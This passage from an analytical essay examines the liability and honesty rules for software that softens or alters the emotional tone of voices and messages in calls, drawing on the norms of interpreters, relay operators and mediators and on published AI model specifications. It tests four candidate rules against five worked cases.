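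The pharmacy could not easily shift the blame to the software either. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable after its website's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about refunds. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

**The EU's AI Act** already imposes disclosure duties on vendors and deployers, but fines under the Act would not compensate Dana. From December 2027, it will also treat most permitted emotion-recognition systems as high-risk. A vendor of a filter that detects anger would then probably have to build in automatic logging, and the pharmacy would have to keep the logs for at least six months and assign someone to oversee the system. The logs could show when the filter acted, but they would not have to include the audio.

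It is uncertain how a court would divide the blame for Dana's injury, because neither the chatbot cases nor the wiretapping lawsuits over call analysis involve harm from an altered tone.

### When the phone network alters the voice

In Dana's case, the network only carried her voice. That could change if operators begin to process speech themselves. On 26 August 2026, Mavenir, which supplies software to mobile operators, announced an agreement to offer Sanas's processing inside operators' core networks (Mavenir, 2026). The companies planned to run joint technical tests before selling it commercially. It could reach many callers, since Mavenir says that more than 300 operators, serving over half the world's mobile subscribers, have used its technology.

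The agreement covers speech enhancement, accent conversion and translation, and the announcement does not mention softening anger or fear. But Mavenir describes a Sanas service that lets 911 dispatchers hear callers in English as they speak, without an interpreter. This is the closest real service to Dana's case. If the English voice sounded calmer than the caller, a dispatcher who did not speak the caller's language would be unlikely to notice. The announcement does not describe how well the service preserves panic.

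Suppose Dana's mobile operator had installed the filter, and neither she nor the pharmacy knew about it. The operator would then be the deployer and would take on most of the pharmacy's responsibility. The pharmacy could not have tested or switched off software it did not know about. Its recorder would have captured only the softened voice, and only the operator could have kept the original.

The operator would know less than the pharmacy about why people ring the helpline, but it would know which number Dana had dialled. So it could leave calls to emergency services and medical helplines unaltered, and let other organisations opt out. If the operator told the pharmacy about the filter and offered to turn it off, the pharmacy would again be partly responsible if it left the filter on. If Dana had turned the filter on herself, she would also bear some responsibility, but only if the operator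 had clearly explained what the filter might hide.

An operator that alters voices also weakens its traditional argument that it only carries other people's messages. The EU's Digital Services Act protects online intermediaries that merely transmit information, provided they do not select or modify it. The Act allows technical changes that preserve the information's integrity. It probably does not cover ordinary phone calls, but the same distinction makes sense for them. Compressing Dana's voice to fit the line would leave her panic audible, while filtering out the panic would change what she communicated.

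The operator and the pharmacy might also both filter the same call. The operator's software could slightly reduce the panic in Dana's voice, and the pharmacy's could remove the rest, with neither change large enough to trigger an alert. To work out which filter mattered, an investigator would need the audio from before the first filter, between the two, and after the second, but no single company would have all three.

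## Honesty rules for a system between two people

Interpreters, telephone relay operators and mediators already stand between people who are talking to each other, and each profession has its own rules about tone.

### Interpreters

Court interpreters have some of the strictest rules. Indiana Courts' *Interpreter Code of Conduct and Procedure & Disciplinary Process* (2021) forbids interpreters to "tone down, improve, summarize, or edit any statements". They must keep obscenities and convey the speaker's tone and emotions in their own voice. A code for court interpreters on the website of Fairfax County, Virginia, gives two reasons for this accuracy: the English record should reflect exactly what the person said, and people who don't speak English should be on an equal footing with those who do. An interpreter who made a furious witness sound calmer would put her at a disadvantage, because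 an English-speaking witness could express her anger in full.

Indiana Courts ask interpreters to convey a speaker's emotional emphasis without "re-enacting or mimicking" the emotions, so an interpreter doesn't have to shout when a witness does. This is a little like a filter that leaves some anger audible. But people in a courtroom also hear the witness's own voice, so a restrained interpreter doesn't hide the witness's emotion from them, whereas a call-centre worker may hear only the filtered voice.

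Medical interpreters work under similar standards. The National Council on Interpreting in Health Care (NCIHC), an American professional body, wants each side to know precisely what the other has said. Under its *National Standards of Practice*, interpreters therefore match the speaker's tone and repeat even rude remarks. NCIHC's *Core Values*, part of a draft revision, adds humour and irony to what an interpreter should preserve. A filter that made a sarcastic "wonderful service" sound like a compliment would fail that standard.

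Medical interpreters can warn people about insults instead of softening them. Under the standards of CHIA (2017), a Californian association of healthcare interpreters, interpreters advise everyone present not to say anything they don't want interpreted. If a patient then insults the doctor, the doctor hears the insult. Interpreters may have to deal with tension between the two sides, but according to *Medical Interpreting Standards of Practice*, it isn't their role to take responsibility for what either side does. A company that installs a tone filter takes on some of that responsibility, because it controls how much hostility reaches the listener.

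Interpreters also have to correct their own mistakes. In Indiana, an interpreter who notices an error while a witness is still testifying must correct it at once, on the record. For a voice filter, the equivalent would be to alert the worker if it classified a voice as aggressive and then, a few seconds later, reclassified it as frightened.

Interpreters' duty of confidentiality has exceptions for danger. An Indiana interpreter who learns of a threat of imminent harm should tell an appropriate authority in the court system. CHIA expects interpreters who know about suicidal intent or domestic violence to tell the healthcare provider, within the law and the institution's policies.

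### Telephone relay operators

In the United States, relay services let people who are deaf or have a speech disability talk to people on ordinary phones. In the oldest form, the user types, an operator reads the words aloud, and the operator types back the reply. The federal rule on these services, 47 CFR 64.604, which the government publishes on eCFR, bars operators from "intentionally altering a relayed conversation". They must relay everything verbatim, with a few exceptions:

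- The relay user specifically asks for a summary.
- The user asks for interpretation of a call in American Sign Language, which has its own grammar.
- Laws against using the telephone system for illegal purposes require something else.

The rules are also somewhat flexible for speech-to-speech calls, in which an operator repeats the words of someone whose speech is hard to understand. The operator may help the conversation proceed if the user stays in control and doesn't object. The user can also have their voice muted, so that the other person hears only the operator.

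The summary and the help with speech both depend on the disabled user's wishes, and the person at the other end can't order a shorter or politer version. The ban on altering conversations doesn't mention tone, and an operator reading typed words aloud has to supply some tone because the text has none. The rule covers only relay services, so it doesn't stop a company from filtering calls to its own helpline.

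Relay operators generally can't keep records of a conversation after the call ends. This protects users' privacy, but an investigator would want those records if a filter had hidden a caller's panic.

### Mediators

Mediators change tone on purpose, and one of their techniques is reframing. *On Civility, Mediation and Ethics Part 2*, a 2015 post on the Kluwer Mediation Blog, describes reframing as partly "recasting toxic language into more palatable forms". If a father shouts that his former wife is stealing his children, the mediator might reply that the father wants more time with them.

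*Trick or Treat* (Coben and Love, 2010) proposes two tests for techniques like this. A technique should help people understand their situation, including what the other side is saying, so that they can decide for themselves. It also shouldn't disadvantage one side or seem devious if people found out. Calling a dispute over custody and visits "parenting arrangements" passes if the mediator uses the phrase with both parents. Pictures of calm seascapes in the room also pass, but a slideshow with a hidden half-second message urging generosity does not. Coben and Love also object to mediators who fake empathy as a tactic, and a similar objection could be raised against software that adds warmth to a salesperson's voice.

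Coben and Love worry about people new to mediation, because an experienced negotiator may recognise a technique that works on a beginner. Call centres have a similar imbalance, since the company can find out exactly what its filter does, while the customer may be ringing for the first time. Coben and Love recommend telling people about the technique, and warn mediators not to assume that disclosure makes it less effective.

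Mediators' duty of honesty is less settled than interpreters'. According to another post on the Kluwer Mediation Blog, *Lying and Mediation* (2013), most codes of conduct for mediators did not address it.

### Why the professions have different rules

When a witness says "I never saw him", her interpreter also says "I", so listeners attribute the interpreter's words and tone to the witness. A mediator who tells a father "you want more time with your children" is restating the father's words as a mediator. The father can reply that this isn't what he meant, and his former wife, if she is in the room, has heard what he said.

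A tone filter is closer to the interpreter, because the sound still seems to come from the caller. The listener has no reason to attribute any of it to software and no easy way to compare it with the original. A reader's filter that writes "Alex would like you to send $200" is closer to the mediator, because the wording shows that somebody is reporting Alex's message. Software can reasonably change a message more when it is obviously summarising someone than when it seems to be that person.

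The professions also work for different people. Indiana's court interpreters serve the court and may not accept money from anyone else for their work on a case. Mediators are supposed to help both sides reach their own decision. A call-centre filter is usually run for the company that bought it, which has an interest in how the call ends. That interest is a reason to hold the company to stricter rules than a mediator, even though its software does a similar job.

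### What Anthropic and OpenAI expect of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents on how their general-purpose AI models should behave. These documents matter more for tools in which a language model rewords a message or chooses what to pass on than for a small program that shifts the pitch of a voice.

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic wants its model Claude to help the people it works with "or on behalf of", and society, without acting deceptively. As worded, the aim of avoiding deception extends beyond the user. Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, quotes Anthropic's argument that honesty matters even more for Claude than for a human, because people need to be able to trust what increasingly capable AIs tell them. Claude should be forthright and avoid both deception and manipulation.

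Claude should never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know, according to the text Mowshowitz quotes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*. *Claude's Constitution is an excellent guide for humans too*, a forum post, explains that Claude can refuse to reveal confidential instructions from the company using it but should admit that they exist. Claude can also choose what to emphasise and frame it compassionately, but shouldn't give deliberately vague answers to placate people.

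OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The first of its five values is being faithful to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty in the Model Spec includes being truthful about what the model does. Another value, care, covers the circumstances of everyone affected, not only the user, and includes following relevant professional norms.

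The Model Spec also discusses a user who might later regret sending an angry email (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). The model can raise this possibility and help the user reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made".

Applying these principles to tone alteration takes interpretation. The email example supports offering Alex a softer draft of the message to Sam and counts against sending it without asking. A model interpreting between a doctor and a patient should presumably follow the norms of medical interpreters, which means preserving the patient's tone. A model negotiating for Sam can be polite to Alex, but inventing distress to get a better deal would be hard to reconcile with either company's principles. A model built on Claude that stood in for Bob in a chat with Alice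 would have to admit to being an AI if Alice sincerely asked.

Both companies' principles are less clear about what they would require for a caller whose tone is softened. OpenAI describes developers as directing an application and users as directing the model's work. In a call centre, the business or its vendor is the developer and the worker is probably the user. The caller is neither, so the model's honesty and its care for people affected would be the caller's main protection. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers and give little guidance on difficult cases. The angry email example has this problem. A harder example would be a message containing both an insult and a threat the reader needs to know about.

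The documents describe how the models should behave, but the models may behave differently. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude might not always live up to the constitution, and it has some specialised models that don't fully fit it. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

### Four candidate rules

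The practices of these professions and companies suggest four rules for tone alteration:

- **Faithful relay.** The system delivers the tone the speaker produced, without making it stronger, weaker or different.
- **Speaker's approval.** The system changes a speaker's tone only in ways that the speaker has approved in advance and can cancel at any time.
- **Shared knowledge.** The system may change tone in any way, provided that both people know beforehand whose tone it changes and how.
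- **No decisive falsehood.** The system never gives the listener a false belief that would change what they decide to do.

Five cases can test these rules. A company softens the voice of an abusive caller. Software makes a worker in Manila sound American to a customer. A man whose voice has become flat from Parkinson's disease uses software to add the warmth he means to express. Sam's filter turns Alex's hostile message into a polite request for the school money and leaves out the threat to withhold the children. Somebody threatens a bank customer into approving a transfer, and the bank's filter makes her frightened voice sound calm.

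| Case | Faithful relay | Speaker's approval | Shared knowledge | No decisive falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive caller | Fails: the worker gets no protection | Fails: the caller can refuse | Mostly works | Works for the worker, but the caller may not know |
| Converted accent | Fails: bans software the worker may want | Works if the worker is free to refuse | Mostly works | Unclear: a prejudiced customer's decision counts too |
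| Speech aid | Fails: keeps a misleading flat voice | Works | Fails: exposes a disability | Works |
| Separated parents | Fails: delivers the insult | Fails: Alex can veto Sam's filter | Fails: the threat can still disappear | Works: the threat has to get through |
| Call under threat | Works | Fails if someone forces the customer to approve | Fails: the fear stays hidden | Fails if the worker knows about the filter |

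### Where each rule fails

Faithful relay suits a courtroom, where losing any of a witness's tone could affect the verdict. Elsewhere it is too strict, since it forbids even the speech aid.

NCIHC's draft revision of the medical standards suggests a fix. It asks interpreters to honour a speaker's "communicative intent", which can show in their tone of voice. If the rule protected the tone a speaker means to convey, it would allow the speech aid. But it would also let a system remove the fear from the bank customer's voice. She is trying to sound calm because the person threatening her is listening, and the fear she can't hide could save her.

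Requiring the speaker's approval treats tone as belonging to the speaker. This is right for the speech aid, and for a worker who is free to choose whether to convert their accent. But it gives the speaker too much power when the listener needs protection. An abusive caller could refuse to let the listener soften the caller's tone, and Alex could stop Sam from filtering messages that Sam could refuse to read. The rule also doesn't protect a listener whom the speaker wants to mislead. At the bank, approval could be worthless, since someone who can force a customer to approve a transfer can also force her to turn on a calming filter.

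Requiring that both people know about the alteration comes closest to what mediators do. It works fairly well in the case of the abusive caller, because it misleads neither the caller nor the worker. With accent conversion, the customer is no longer deceived about the voice, but may treat the worker just as badly once they know. The man with Parkinson's disease would have to explain himself to everyone he calls.

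Knowing about a filter doesn't restore what it removes. Even if Sam and Alex both know that Sam receives polite summaries of what Alex says, Sam can still miss a threat.

The rule "no decisive falsehood" needs a test for which beliefs are decisive. Suppose a bank worker refers a transfer for checks whenever there seems to be at least a 1% chance that someone is forcing the customer to make it. A frightened voice suggests a 10% chance and a calm one 0.1%. Making a frightened customer sound calm would therefore stop the worker from referring the transfer, so the rule forbids it. The rule allows a company to soften a caller's anger about a wrong bill if the worker would correct the bill either way.

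Suppose the worker knows about the filter and allows for it by raising the estimate for calm voices to 0.5%. The new estimate may be accurate on average, so the worker has no false belief. But 0.5% is still below 1%, so the frightened customer's transfer goes through. Combining this rule with shared knowledge doesn't help, because the software has hidden the customer's fear, the one fact that mattered, without misleading anyone.

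The rule has two other gaps. It protects only the listener, so a company could let callers believe that the worker had heard their anger. It also treats all decisions alike. If a customer would hang up on anyone in Manila out of prejudice, then falsely believing that the worker is American changes the customer's decision, and the rule seems to give that customer a right to the truth. Customers can have better reasons to care about location, so the company should be honest about it, but that doesn't entitle them to hear the worker's original accent.

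### A combination that handles most cases

No single rule handles all five cases, but parts of them can work together, in this order of priority:

1. Where fear could be a sign of danger, as on emergency calls and checks on large transfers, the company doesn't soften callers' voices.
2. No alteration gives either person a false belief that would change a decision they are entitled to make.
3. Speakers control alterations that serve them, and can refuse without a penalty.
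4. Listeners may soften what they hear if they can still find out what the original was like. A company that does this for its workers tells both the workers and the callers.

The worker now hears the bank customer's fear without depending on software to recognise it. The abusive caller knows about the filter but can't veto it, and the worker can check how angry the caller sounds. The man with Parkinson's disease can use his speech aid without announcing it, because it gives people a more accurate idea of how he feels. That reason wouldn't apply if he used the same software to fake distress and get an ambulance sooner.

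Sam can keep the filter, but it has to pass on the threat in neutral words, such as "Alex says you won't see the children this weekend unless the money arrives by Friday." Alex may wrongly believe that Sam read the insult, but that is unlikely to affect any decision Alex is entitled to make, so Sam doesn't have to reveal the filter. If Alex is abusive, revealing it might lead Alex to look for another way to send insults.

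Accent conversion is still the hardest of the five cases. The worker can choose it, and the company can be honest about where the worker is, but that honesty may bring back some of the prejudice the worker wanted to avoid. It is also hard to guarantee that the worker can refuse without a penalty.

The combination has other weaknesses. Someone threatening a customer could still make her use a calming filter on her own phone, and the bank might not be able to detect it. Companies would have to decide which calls are dangerous enough for the first rule, and an ordinary complaint line will occasionally receive a call from someone in danger. Workers on emergency lines would get the least protection from shouting, so they would need more protection of other kinds, such as breaks and support from colleagues.

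### When someone asks whether anything changed

Anyone who sincerely asks whether software has altered a message should never get a false denial. Anthropic's approach to confidential instructions is a good model. Under a similar rule, a company could keep the technical settings private and a speaker could keep their reasons private, but neither should deny the alteration.

Most voice filters can't answer questions, so callers will ask the worker about the filter. The company therefore has to tell workers what the software does and allow them to tell callers. A worker whose script requires them to deny using a filter would be lying on the company's behalf.

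These answers would suit the five cases:

| Case | Who asks | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive caller | The caller | "Yes, software makes your voice sound calmer to me. It doesn't change your words, and my screen shows that you sound angry." |
| Converted accent | The customer | "Yes, software changes my accent. I'm in the Philippines." |
| Speech aid | The listener | "Yes, I use software to control how my voice sounds." |
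| Separated parents | Alex | "The app can shorten messages and remove insults. We don't share a reader's settings." |
| Call under threat | The bank worker | "No, this line doesn't soften callers' voices." |

The answer about the app neither confirms nor denies that Sam uses the filter. This works only if the company gives the same answer about every reader. If the company said "no" whenever the filter was off, Alex could work out that a refusal to answer meant Sam's filter was on.

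A true answer can still mislead. If someone asks about a caller's voice, the reply "We never change what our customers say" is accurate about the caller's words, but the listener will probably take it to mean that nothing has changed.

The answer should also cover the rest of the call. If the filter is on but hasn't altered anything so far, the worker can say so. If the phone network may have its own filter, the company can answer only for its own software and should say that it doesn't know about anyone else's.

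If a bank broke the first rule and used a filter on calls like the threatened customer's, the system should show the answer silently on the worker's screen and let the worker replay the original voice. Announcing aloud that the customer sounded frightened could put her in more danger, because the person threatening her might hear it.
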